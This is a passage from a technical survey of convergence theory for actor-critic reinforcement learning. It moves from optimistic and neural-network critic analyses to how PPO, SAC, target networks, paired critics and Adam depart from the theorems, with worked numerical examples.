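The result covers only the tabular case, because off-policy TD can diverge with function approximation. Gradient TD avoids this divergence, but it updates two sets of weights on two timescales, so adding the actor would give three coupled sequences. Hamza and Chen leave open whether their argument extends to that case.

A policy can also be able to reach every state but visit some of them very rarely. Suppose 20 states lie in a row, and one action moves forward, or stays put in the last state, while the other returns to the start. A policy that picks either action with equal probability spends only 2⁻¹⁹ of its time in the last state, about two steps in a million. The environment satisfies the condition, but the factor 1/μ_min⁴ is about 10²³.

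### Optimism

An algorithm can do better by seeking out the states it knows least about. Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, prove a bound for one such actor-critic method, NORA, in tasks with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. They make assumptions about the critic's function class ℱ rather than the policies. ℱ must contain the best policy's Q function exactly, and an auxiliary class must contain the one-step look-ahead target of every critic in ℱ.

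NORA keeps a confidence set of all critics in ℱ that fit the past data almost as well as possible. For each state and action, the actor uses the highest value that any critic in the set assigns, an approach called optimism. In the row of 20 states, some critics in the set still assign a high value to the untried forward action, so the actor tries it. Either the value is high, or the new data remove those critics from the set.

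NORA's critic estimates the values of the best policy, not those of the current actor. Tan and colleagues show that if the critic follows the actor, its target keeps moving, which forces frequent updates and undermines the optimism. Each update also enlarges the set of policies that the actor might reach, all of which the bound has to cover. With the best policy as a fixed target, NORA can recompute its confidence set only when the current critic fits the data noticeably worse than the best alternative. This happens at most about dH log T times in T episodes, where d measures how hard the problem is to explore. After each recomputation, the actor resets to uniform action probabilities and then takes natural policy gradient steps using the new critic, so it doesn't have to slowly undo the effects of the old one.

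The number d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many times a critic that fits all the data so far can turn out wrong somewhere new. A critic's Bellman error at a state-action pair is the difference between its prediction and the reward plus its highest prediction for the next state. Formally, d is the length of the longest sequence of distributions over state-action pairs, each matched with a critic, that meets two conditions for some threshold no smaller than a chosen accuracy. First, each critic's squared Bellman errors, averaged under every earlier distribution and added up, come to at most the square of the threshold. Second, each critic's average Bellman error under its own distribution is larger than the threshold.

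For a table, d is roughly the number of state-action pairs, because each surprise must occur at a new pair. For linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, d is roughly the number of features. NORA's theorem uses the version of d in which each distribution is concentrated on a single state-action pair.

If d grows no faster than log T, NORA finds a policy within ε of the best after order

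dH⁵ log|𝒜|/ε² + dH⁴ log|ℱ|/ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors in T. Here |ℱ| is the number of critics in the class, or the number needed to approximate all of them if the class is infinite. The best earlier bound for actor-critic methods with general function classes was of order ε⁻³, and Tan and colleagues argue that it may really be ε⁻⁴, because its proof leaves out the growth of the policy class.

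In the row of 20 states, d is about 40, and the 2⁻¹⁹ doesn't appear in the bound. The guarantee is still far from practical, because with H = 100, ε = 1 and a constant of 1, the first term alone is about 280 billion episodes.

NORA also needs a lot of computation. It stores all past data and maximises over the whole confidence set for every state, action and step. With a neural network critic, each maximisation is a separate constrained search over the network's weights, and deciding which critics belong to the set requires further fitting. NORA recomputes these only at its rare updates, but with d = 40, H = 100 and a million episodes, that still allows up to about 55,000 recomputations. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that optimism is difficult to implement with deep networks.

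They also prove that offline data can replace optimism. If a dataset collected in advance covers the states and actions of the best policy well enough, a critic that fits all the data gives the same ε⁻² rate. The dataset needs on the order of c\*dH⁴/ε² samples, where c\* is a concentrability coefficient for the best policy alone. Relying on this guarantee requires knowing before training that the data cover the best policy, which hasn't been found yet.

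Their experiments use substitutes that need less computation. On a Tetris task with linear features, they replaced the maximisation with a bonus for unfamiliar features. NORA's total shortfall grew like √T, as the theory predicts, but it did slightly worse than a standard optimistic method without a separate actor. In the neural network experiments, the variant based on a critic of the best policy's values started from offline data, left out the policy resets and took the highest value among 10 sampled actions. It outperformed Cal-QL, an established method for combining offline and online data, but the theorem doesn't cover that variant.

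## What changes when the critic is a neural network?

The convergence proofs for TD critics so far all need V̂ to be linear in its weights. If ω\* is the TD fixed point of a linear critic, then φ(s)·(ω\* − ω) equals V̂\*(s) − V̂(s), and this identity makes the average update point towards ω\*. A neural critic moves its weights by βδ∇V̂(s;ω), and the gradient changes as the weights change, so the identity fails. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that TD with a nonlinear critic can diverge even on data from the policy being evaluated.

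### Wide networks that stay near their starting weights

Most theorems about neural critics recover the identity approximately. They make the network very wide and keep its weights close to their random starting values. With one hidden layer of m neurons, the critic is

V̂(s;w) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r σ(w_r·s)

where σ is the activation function. The output signs b_r are +1 or −1 at random and never change, so training adjusts only the weights w_r, which start at random values w₀. Close to w₀,

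V̂(s;w) ≈ V̂(s;w₀) + ∇V̂(s;w₀)·(w − w₀)

The right side is linear in w, with ∇V̂(s;w₀) replacing φ(s) as a fixed vector of random features. This is often called the neural tangent kernel regime.

We can bound the error of this approximation if states have length at most 1, the slope of σ is at most 1, and this slope changes by at most 1 per unit of input. GeLU, a common activation, roughly satisfies the conditions on σ. If the weights of neuron r move a distance d_r, its output differs from its linear approximation by at most d_r²/2. If all the weights together move at most R, the d_r² sum to at most R², so the network's approximation error is at most R²/(2√m). The prediction can still change by up to R, because the small changes in many neurons add up. Making the network four times as wide therefore halves the bound on the linearisation error, while its predictions can still change as much.

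The required width can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, while the untrained network predicts something near 0, so R has to be about 100. The bound is then 5000/√m, and reducing it to 1 takes 25 million neurons.

With this device, the critic can't learn features. Each neuron's weights start with a length of around 1 and move by only about R/√m, which is 0.01 for R = 10 and a million neurons, so the neuron responds to almost the same states after training as before. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, these analyses assume in effect that the features don't depend on the data. Suppose the value depends on one combination of 50 sensor readings. An ordinary network could turn some of its neurons towards that combination, but a linearised network has to use its random starting directions, which in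 50 dimensions are nearly at right angles to it, with a typical cosine of about 0.14.

### The first global guarantees

*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used this device to prove the first global guarantees for actor-critic with neural networks. The actor and critic each have one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Neuron r outputs w_r·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x encodes the state and action. It contributes the feature (b_r/√m)x when it is on, meaning w_r·x > 0, and 0 when it is off. For a given x, this feature changes only if training switches the neuron on or off. Few neurons switch if their weights barely move and the data don't cluster near the switching points.

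For a fixed policy and a fixed R, TD learning then reduces the critic's mean squared error to order m^(−1/4) after order m steps. The error falls slowly as the width m grows, so halving the root-mean-square error takes 256 times as many neurons.

The actor is a softmax policy whose scores come from a second network with the same shape and starting weights as the critic. Both networks stay near those weights, so their features nearly coincide and the critic's features are approximately compatible with the actor's. The best policy found in T natural-gradient updates then falls short of the optimum by order 1/√T. This requires a width m of order T⁶, because the actor multiplies its network's output, and with it the linearisation error, by a factor that grows to √T. If the constants are 1, a hundred updates need a trillion neurons. Each update also needs a newly trained critic, which takes order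 m TD steps. Getting within ε of the optimum takes order ε⁻² updates, so training the critics alone takes order ε⁻¹⁴ samples.

For the ordinary policy gradient, Wang and colleagues show when a stationary point is nearly optimal. By the performance difference lemma, the actor's shortfall from the best policy is proportional to a weighted average of the actor's advantages over its own visits. The weight ρ(s,a) is the best policy's visit frequency divided by the actor's. If ρ is a weighted sum of the actor's features plus a term that depends only on the state, the average is the same weighted sum of the gradient's components, so it is zero when the gradient is zero. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the network can represent ρ. For the nearly worst policy in the two-state environment, ρ is a million for going up in High, far more than a network with a moderate R could output.

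Wang and colleagues train a critic from scratch for every policy. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (Fu, Yang and Wang, 2020) instead updates the critic once per actor update and allows networks of any depth. Each update fits the critic to the reward plus γ times the previous critic's prediction for the next state and action. Apart from fitting error, the critic's error for the newest policy is then at most γ times the sum of its old error and the change in Q caused by the latest actor update. At γ = 0.99, this part of the error settles at no more than 99 times the change in Q per update. The actor's step size is 1/√K for K updates, so this part of the error shrinks as K grows, and the average shortfall falls like 1/√K.

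This is single-timescale in a loose sense, since each update is a full regression on fresh independent samples. For linear critics, Fu and colleagues need order ε⁻² samples per update and ε⁻⁴ in total. The total falls to ε⁻² if every update reuses one fixed dataset from a behaviour policy. They also assume a finite concentrability coefficient that covers every sequence of policies.

### From ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻² samples

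*Closing the Gap* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample complexity of ε⁻⁶ for the deep version of Fu and colleagues' method. It lists ε⁻⁴ for a 2022 analysis by Semih Cayci, Niao He and R. Srikant of natural actor-critic with an entropy bonus and one hidden layer. Accounts of the 2022 analysis differ on whether it allows correlated data from a trajectory.

Their own result needs ε⁻³ samples, and it covers the last policy, continuous states and actions, and correlated data. The algorithm collects a batch of transitions with the current policy and then fits the critic several times, each time towards targets computed from the previous fit. The actor then takes a step of length α/k in the direction of its gradient estimate, where k counts the actor updates. A short calculation explains the exponent. Suppose that the gradient norm is at least μ times the shortfall Δ_k, and that the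 gradient estimate is off by at most e. If L bounds how fast ∇J changes with the actor's parameters, then

Δ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − αμ/k) Δ_k + 2αe/k + α²L/(2k²)

If αμ is greater than 1, the shortfall after K updates is about 2e/μ plus a term of order 1/K. So order 1/ε updates, each with a critic accurate to order ε, bring the shortfall down to order ε. Each critic takes order ε⁻² samples, so the total is order ε⁻³. But if αμ is 0.1, the second term shrinks only like K^(−0.1), and α is hard to choose well because μ is usually unknown and can be tiny.

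Gaur and colleagues criticise earlier work for combining linearised networks with independent samples, but their own algorithm still projects the critic's weights onto a ball of radius 1/(1−γ) around each fit's random starting weights.

*On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, avoids that restriction but needs ε⁻⁴ samples. It uses the fact that, on a fixed dataset, a rectified linear neuron is described by which data points switch it on. Given these on-off patterns, fitting the network is a convex problem, which has no bad local optima. There are usually far too many patterns to list, so the algorithm samples some by checking which data points have a positive inner product with a random vector. The method therefore again relies on fixed random features, of almost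 the same form as in Wang and colleagues' analysis, but the weights on them may move far from their starting values.

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Optimal Global Convergence for Actor-Critic with General Policy and Neural Critic Parametrization*, obtained a sample complexity of order ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors, for discounted rewards. Their critic can have many layers but needs a smooth activation. The algorithm discards most of the data to weaken the dependence between successive samples. According to Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, methods of this kind have to know the mixing time in advance and keep only one transition per mixing time, or one in 300 if the mixing time is 300 steps.

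Satheesh and colleagues avoid both problems by using runs of random length, the technique that earlier gave ε⁻² for linear critics under average reward. They also require the average of a second signal, such as a safety score, to be at least zero. The actor maximises the reward plus λ times this second signal, and the algorithm raises λ when the constraint is violated and lowers it otherwise. Two neural critics estimate the values for the reward and the second signal. Both the shortfall in reward and the violation of the constraint fall like T^(−1/4), so reaching error ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples. In their comparison, the best result for the same problem with a linear critic is T^(−1/2). The critic's update multiplies the error by the network's gradient at the starting weights instead of the current ones, so the algorithm itself uses fixed random features.

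| Analysis | Critic | Data | Samples for a shortfall of ε, up to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One hidden layer | Independent | ε⁻¹⁴, counting the width |
| Fu and colleagues | Many layers | Independent | ε⁻⁶ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2023 | One hidden layer | Correlated | ε⁻⁴ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | Many layers | Correlated | ε⁻³ |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Many layers | Correlated, mostly discarded | ε⁻² |
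| Satheesh and colleagues | Many layers | Correlated, with constraints | ε⁻⁴ |

All these counts come on top of whatever error the networks' limited ability to represent values and policies leaves behind, including transfer error.

### One actor step per transition

The global results above use many samples for each actor update. A 2023 paper by Haoxing Tian, Alex Olshevsky and Yannis Paschalidis is closer to practical single-timescale methods. It covers networks with many layers but only finitely many states and actions. After T training steps with m neurons per layer, its bound on the average squared gradient norm is of order 1/√T + 1/√m, up to logarithms. The second term doesn't shrink with training. If the constants are 1, it is about 0.06 with 256 neurons per layer and 0.01 with 10,000.

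Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, object that practitioners fix the width before training and don't increase it with T. They prove a bound without the width term, for continuous states and actions, average reward and a single trajectory. The algorithm is the textbook online one from the start of this report, with ∇V̂(s;ω) in place of φ(s) and a projection that keeps the critic's weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. For actor steps of c/√T, with a small enough constant c, and critic steps of 1/√T, three averages are all of order

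(log T)²/√T + ε_app

The proof solves three coupled inequalities, as in Chen and Zhao's small-gain argument for linear critics. The inequalities involve the squared error of the average-reward estimate, the squared distance of the critic's weights from the best ones, ω\*(θ), and the squared gradient norm.

The width term disappears because Chen and colleagues' proof lets the linearisation error shrink as the critic's weights approach ω\*. When the weights are a distance z from ω\*, replacing the network by its linear approximation adds an error of at most a constant times h·z², where h measures how fast the network's gradient changes and is of order 1/√m. Tian and colleagues bound z by a constant here, which leaves a permanent term of order 1/√m. Chen and colleagues keep the z² and compare it with TD learning's pull towards ω\*, which is λz² for some λ > 0. If the network is wide enough that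 the linearisation error is at most half of this pull, the critic still converges without any further increase in width.

### What the fixed-width theorem assumes

The strength of the pull is λ = λ₁²λ₂, and each factor comes from an assumption. The first assumption is that different weights give different predictions:

‖V̂(ω) − V̂(ω\*)‖ ≥ λ₁ ‖ω − ω\*‖

for every ω the critic can reach and every policy, where the norm on the left measures differences over the whole state space. Taken literally, this fails whenever swapping two neurons with the same output coefficient leads to another allowed set of weights, because the swap changes the weights and leaves every prediction the same.

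Even when no such swap is possible, λ₁ shrinks as the network grows. Near ω\*, the squared difference in predictions depends on the integral of ∇V̂∇V̂ᵀ over the states, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvalues sum to the integral of ‖∇V̂‖², which stays bounded as the network gets wider. The smallest eigenvalue and λ₁² are therefore at most a constant divided by the number of weights. In an environment with fewer states than the network has weights, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and no positive λ₁ works.

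This undermines the requirement that the network be wide enough to satisfy 8uh ≤ λ, where u bounds the sizes of the quantities in the algorithm. A critic with 3 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 16,768 trainable weights. If all other constants are 1, λ is at most 0.00006, while 8h is about 0.7, which is 12,000 times too large. With 512 neurons per layer, it is 93,000 times too large. Widening the network makes h smaller, but λ falls faster, so a larger width doesn't help. The constants could in principle differ by enough for a particular network to satisfy the requirement, but the argument that some large width always works is not sound.

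The second assumption concerns exploration. Let D multiply a function by the long-run density of states, and let P replace it by its expected value at the next step. For every policy and every network, the assumption requires

⟨V̂, D(I − P)V̂⟩ ≥ λ₂ ‖V̂‖²

As with linear critics, the left side is half the mean squared change in V̂ from one state to the next. If V̂ is a nonzero constant, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so the assumption fails. The network has no bias terms, but with sigmoid activations it can output a constant, because setting the last hidden layer's weights to zero makes every neuron in that layer output 0.5 in every state. Weights close to their random starting values can't all be zero, but the proof applies the assumption to the difference between two networks. A wide network can raise its predictions by nearly the same amount everywhere with a small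 change in its weights, and λ₂ has to be small enough for the assumption to hold for every such change.

Discounting would remove this problem, because with γ < 1 the left side would be at least (1−γ) times the mean square of V̂ over the visited states. Under average reward, adding a constant to every prediction is harmless, so a corrected theorem could probably ignore such constants in both assumptions. With a linear critic, one can choose features that can't combine into a nonzero constant.

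Two other conditions are harder to meet for a neural critic than for a linear one. The best weights ω\*(θ) have to change smoothly with the policy, but a network may have many equally good sets of weights, and ω\*(θ) could jump between them. The approximation error ε_app also has to be small, but the projection keeps the critic near its starting point, where its predictions can change only by a bounded amount. Chen and colleagues argue that ε_app can be made arbitrarily small because neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but that result is for networks with unrestricted weights.

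### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues first ran the algorithm on Pendulum, a simulated task in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They plotted the average squared gradient norm against T on logarithmic axes for five runs, and after about 250 iterations the points fall along a line with slope −0.51.

The experiment's convergence rate matches the T^(−1/2) usually quoted for the theory. But the bound also has a (log T)² factor, so its log-log slope is only −0.21 at T = 1000 and −0.36 at a million. The algorithm converged faster than the bound there, which an upper bound allows. Convergence at this rate also doesn't show that the theorem's assumptions hold, since the algorithm could converge this way for other reasons. The experiment uses a Gaussian policy, for which ∇log π is unbounded, while the theorem requires it to be bounded, as it is for a truncated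 Gaussian.

The second set of experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the actor controls the joints of simulated robots. The comparison below gives final rewards averaged over five runs. The column for TD3, a widely used deep actor-critic algorithm from 2018, gives approximate scores after a million steps from the paper that introduced it. That paper did not include Humanoid or Swimmer.

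| Task | Linear critic | Two layers of 128 | Two layers of 512 | Best network tested | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 797 | 1587 | 949 | 1825 | 4400 |
| HalfCheetah | 299 | 1426 | 1692 | 2250 | 9600 |
| Hopper | 61 | 534 | 749 | 749 | 3600 |
| Humanoid | 187 | 291 | 449 | 546 | – |
| Swimmer | 36 | 221 | 223 | 251 | – |
| Walker2d | 811 | 1401 | 997 | 1401 | 4700 |

The neural critics beat the linear one on every task, but the linear critic has only six features, each a Gaussian bump around one point in the state space. HalfCheetah's state has 17 dimensions, too many for six bumps to represent a value function in any detail. The comparison shows that a very small linear critic performs poorly, but we can't infer much from it about linear critics with hundreds or thousands of features.

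The algorithm that the theorem covers is much weaker than the algorithms people use. The best networks score between a fifth and two fifths of what TD3 scores. These ratios are rough because the task versions and training lengths may differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. In Ant, a robot that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1000, so a score of 1825 means only modest forward progress.

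The scores also don't rise steadily with width. On Ant and Walker2d, networks with 512 neurons per layer scored lower than those with 128, although wider networks are closer to linear and should fit the theory better. Small differences between configurations deserve little weight, because the same network, with two layers of 128, appears in both the width and the depth comparison and scored 220.5 on Swimmer in one and 201.2 in the other.

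### Analyses in which the features move

How far each neuron has to move depends on how the critic scales its output. If the critic divides the sum over its N neurons by N^β, each neuron has to move by an amount of order N^(β−1) to change the prediction by a fixed amount. This distance goes to zero as the network widens when β = 1/2, as in the linearised networks. When β = 1, the mean-field scaling, it stays about the same at any width, so each neuron's feature can change.

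Zhang and colleagues analysed the mean-field case in 2021, with one hidden layer and an extra factor α multiplying the output. They let the width go to infinity, so that a probability distribution over neurons describes the critic, and they let the step sizes go to zero, so that training becomes a flow in continuous time. The actor's update turns into

dπ(a|s)/dt = π(a|s) Â(s,a)

where Â is the critic's estimate of the advantage. Biologists know this equation as replicator dynamics, in which a type with above-average fitness becomes more common. The rest of the argument follows the proof for natural policy gradient and, for a training time T, gives

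average shortfall ≤ K₀/T + 4κ · average critic error

where K₀ is the actor's initial Kullback–Leibler distance from the best policy, averaged over the best policy's states. The term for the size of the actor's steps vanishes in continuous time. The factor κ compares the best policy's visits with a fixed base distribution, which the algorithm mixes into the critic's training data. It therefore doesn't depend on which policies training produces, but the learner has to be able to sample from that distribution.

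Zhang and colleagues prove that when the critic learns on a much faster timescale than the actor, the critic's average error goes to zero, so the actor reaches the best policy. During training, the distribution of neurons moves a distance of order 1/α from its starting point, and the proof requires a large α, so the features can change only a little. The theorem does not show that this change improves the critic.

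Lam, Sirignano and Wang (2026), in *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also take the width to infinity, but with β = 1/2, so the neurons stay near their starting weights. Their algorithm updates both networks after every transition on one trajectory. In the limit, the critic converges to the true values and the actor to a stationary point. Because the environment has finitely many states and actions, an infinitely wide critic can fit any table of values, so approximation error disappears. The algorithm explores by occasionally choosing a random action, and they show that the rate of these actions has to fall more slowly than the actor's step size. Otherwise the critic would get too little data about rare actions to track the changing policy.

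Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, study the values of β between 1/2 and 1. For all of them, the networks approach the same kind of limit as the width grows, with a critic that learns the true values and an actor that reaches a stationary point. The scalings differ in how far a finite network is from that limit. The random starting weights contribute fluctuations of order N^(1/2−β), while the movement of the neurons contributes a correction of order N^(β−1). For a network with 10,000 neurons and constants of 1, these are:

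| β | Fluctuations from random starting weights | Movement of each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The larger of the fluctuations and the non-random correction is smallest at β = 0.75. But in their experiments, Georgoudios and colleagues found the fastest convergence near β = 1, where the fluctuations are smallest, and they suggest that the non-random correction fades quickly during training. Their theorem covers only β below 1, so the neurons still don't move in its infinite-width limit.

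## How do deep RL algorithms and their critics depart from the theorems?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two of the most widely used deep actor-critic algorithms, build on the ideas of the textbook online algorithm but add mechanisms that most convergence theorems leave out. These mechanisms change how much of the critic's error reaches the actor.

### One PPO iteration

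John Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tuned it by grid search on three simulated robots in MuJoCo. With their settings, one iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy, π_old, for 2048 steps and store the data.
2. Compute the TD error δ_t at every step, with γ = 0.99.
3. Estimate each advantage as Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with λ = 0.95. The critic's training target is V̂(s_t) + Â_t.
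4. Shift and scale the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Go through the batch ten times, updating the actor to raise the objective below and the critic to fit its targets by least squares.
6. Discard the data.

Let ρ be the ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). The actor's objective is the batch average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·Â )

where clip moves any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end. Once the actor has made a good-looking action 20% more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing.

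The actor's learning rate in these settings is 1.3 to 2.5 times the critic's, but the single-timescale theorems require the actor's steps to be a small fraction of the critic's.

### One SAC step

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced SAC in 2018. It trains two critics, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each, called a target network. It also adds an entropy bonus, −c log π(a|s), to each reward. In a typical implementation, one step runs as follows:

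1. Take one action and store the transition in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million transitions.
2. Draw 256 transitions at random from the buffer, and for each one draw a new next action a′ from the current policy.
3. Move both critics towards r + γ[min(Q̂₁, Q̂₂)(s′,a′) − c log π(a′|s′)], using the target networks for Q̂₁ and Q̂₂.
4. Draw a new action in each sampled state and update the actor to raise min(Q̂₁, Q̂₂) − c log π, passing the gradient through the critics into the action.
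5. Adjust c to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level, and move each target network 0.5% of the way towards its critic.

PPO's actor compares actions mainly by the rewards that followed them. SAC's actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, so observed rewards affect it only through the critic. A critic can be accurate for every action and still move the actor in the wrong direction, because a small error can have a large slope. For example, an error of 0.1·sin(10a), where a is the action, never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 1.

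### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues call the weighted sum of TD errors generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error. Each TD error contains γe(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t), and most of these terms cancel in the sum. For data from the current policy, the expected estimate is

A(s_t,a_t) − e(s_t) + γ(1−λ) E[ e(s_{t+1}) + γλe(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)²e(s_{t+3}) + … ]

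The term −e(s_t) is the same for every action, so it doesn't bias the gradient. The rest of the error equals the one-step bias described earlier when λ = 0 and vanishes when λ = 1, where the critic's error can only add noise.

With PPO's settings, the error in any single later state has a weight of at most 0.05, but the weights add up to 0.83. How much GAE reduces the bias therefore depends on how long an action's influence lasts. In the two-room example, the critic overrated Left relative to Right by 0.2, which made a one-step actor choose Left. Under GAE, the same error favours Left by only 0.01, because the action determines only the next room, so the actor chooses Right, which is better by 0.19. If the action had instead led permanently to states that the critic overrates by 0.2, the bias would be 0.17, close to the one-step actor's 0.2.

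If each reward carries independent noise with variance 1, the GAE estimate has a variance of about 8.7, compared with 1 for one-step TD and 50 for full returns.

### Clipping and repeated passes

At the start of a PPO iteration, every probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1, so clipping does nothing and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to prove that, for Gaussian policies with fixed covariance, the smallest squared gradient norm over K updates falls like 1/K. The proof assumes exact expectations, so it leaves out sampling noise.

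Clipping slows the damage from a wrong critic but does not stop it. Suppose a one-step critic favours Left in every iteration, as in the two rooms, and the actor initially chooses Left with probability 0.001. If each iteration raises this probability by 20%, the actor chooses Left about half the time after 34 iterations, or about 70,000 steps.

Repeated passes over a batch save environment steps, but after the first update the data no longer come from the current policy. The ratio ρ corrects for the change in the sampled action's probability, but not for the later rewards and states in the advantage estimate, which still come from π_old. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) attributes the scarcity of convergence theory for PPO to data reuse, clipping, and the bias of PPO's objective.

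Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, also analyze the critic's training. The algorithm updates the actor and critic together K times on each batch of B complete trajectories. The critic fits full returns instead of bootstrapped targets, and the proof is another small-gain argument. The coupling between actor and critic is proportional to the square of their step-size ratio and to the square of the sum of GAE weights. At λ = 1 the coupling is zero, so the theorem no longer limits the step-size ratio.

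Their bound on the average squared gradient has an error floor that further updates don't remove. Let D be the largest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and current policies during an iteration, H the episode length, G a bound on the norm of ∇log π and A_max a bound on the advantage estimates. The drift of the policy and the clipping contribute

32 G²A_max² D · [ (1+√H)² + (1+1/0.2)² ]

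to the floor. The √H appears because divergences add up over an episode. Two policies that differ by 0.01 per step differ by 10 over 1000 steps, which is enough for them to produce almost entirely different trajectories. The last term would be larger for a narrower clipping range, since more samples would then fall outside it. Su and colleagues caution that this describes the bound and not necessarily the actual bias.

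If D shrinks during training and the batches grow, the squared gradient falls like T^(−2/5) after T updates. Reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε^(−7/2) new trajectories.

### Replay buffers

In a million-step run, SAC uses each transition 256 times on average, but it uses one stored at step 1000 about 1800 times and one stored halfway through about 180 times. Reuse reduces statistical error for a given amount of experience. The replay buffer also preserves data about states that the current policy no longer visits.

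SAC trains on off-policy data from a replay buffer, and TD with function approximation can diverge on such data. The ε⁻² guarantee of Kumar and colleagues allows a buffer, but only with tabular critics, whereas SAC's critics are neural networks.

### Target networks

A target network keeps the critic's targets nearly still while the critic learns. The earlier off-policy example, with a feature of 1 in Low and 2 in High, shows its limits. If the target network has weight ω̄ and the critic fits its targets fully, the critic's new weight is

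γE[φφ′]ω̄ / E[φ²] = 2.82ω̄/2.5 ≈ 1.13ω̄

Each time the algorithm copies the critic into the target network, the weight grows by 13%, so the critic still diverges. On the policy's own data, each copy multiplies the weight by 0.97, so it shrinks to the correct value of zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes more generally that target networks steady the critic's training but do not change where it converges.

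*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two more favourable results. In 2021, Shangtong Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for a linear critic with a target network and regularisation. In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.5 lowers the factor from 1.13 to 0.94. In 2023, Mattie Fellows and colleagues showed that infrequent target updates can stabilise off-policy TD even with nonlinear critics. Their result must depend on further conditions, because in the example less frequent updates only bring the factor closer to 1.13.

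*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies periodic and gradual target updates for a critic whose target uses the best next action. The linear update changes whenever a different action becomes the best, so the analysis has to cover every sequence of such changes. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) treats TD learning with a target network as a general operator. The framework allows random samples and inner updates that are not gradient steps, and the paper applies it to a simple TD problem.

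Target networks also add tracking error. At 0.5% per update, SAC's copies lag about 200 updates behind its critics.

### Paired critics

An actor that maximises a critic's estimate tends to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates. If two actions have a true value of 0 and the critic's estimates have independent standard normal errors, the higher estimate averages 0.56. With ten such actions, the highest averages 1.54. Bootstrapping passes the overestimate on to earlier states. If it recurs at every step, the accumulated error can reach 99 times the one-step overestimate at γ = 0.99.

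Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger measured critic overestimation in their 2018 paper introducing TD3. They compared a critic's average prediction with the discounted returns the policy earned when started from states in the replay buffer. DDPG, an earlier algorithm with a single critic, clearly overestimated values on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. Using the smaller of two critics' estimates as the target greatly reduced the overestimation.

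Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates works because the critics may not overestimate the same actions. If their errors were independent, the second critic's estimate would be right on average for the action the first rates highest, and the minimum could not exceed that estimate. In practice, the critics share data and targets, so their errors are correlated. The minimum also tends to underestimate values. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because an actor avoids underestimated actions, so the error spreads less.

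Removing the paired critics from TD3 cut the final return on Ant from about 4200 to 850, but had little effect on HalfCheetah. The convergence proof for the method covers only the tabular case, where each critic stores a separate value for every state-action pair.

### Adam

The theorems in this report use plain gradient steps, whereas PPO and SAC use Adam. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The usual decay rates are 0.9 and 0.999, respectively, so the second average responds about 100 times more slowly.

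Adam's usual decay rates can produce unusually large steps when the critic's targets move. If gradients have been tiny for a long time and then jump to a new constant level, the average gradient catches up within about twenty steps, while the divisor is still small. The steps then reach about 6.6 times the learning rate, whereas with equal decay rates they would never exceed it. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in 2023 that PPO's performance can collapse in long runs with the usual rates and that equal rates help.

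### Rewards that change during training

SAC's reward includes an entropy bonus whose coefficient c changes, and PPO rescales its rewards during training. Hu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Finite-time Convergence Analysis of Actor-Critic with Evolving Reward*, analyse the online algorithm with a linear critic when the reward's parameters can change at every step. Let F be the mean squared change in those parameters per step. With both step sizes proportional to 1/√t, they bound the average squared gradient, up to constants, by

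1/√T + F√T + √(F/T) + ε_app

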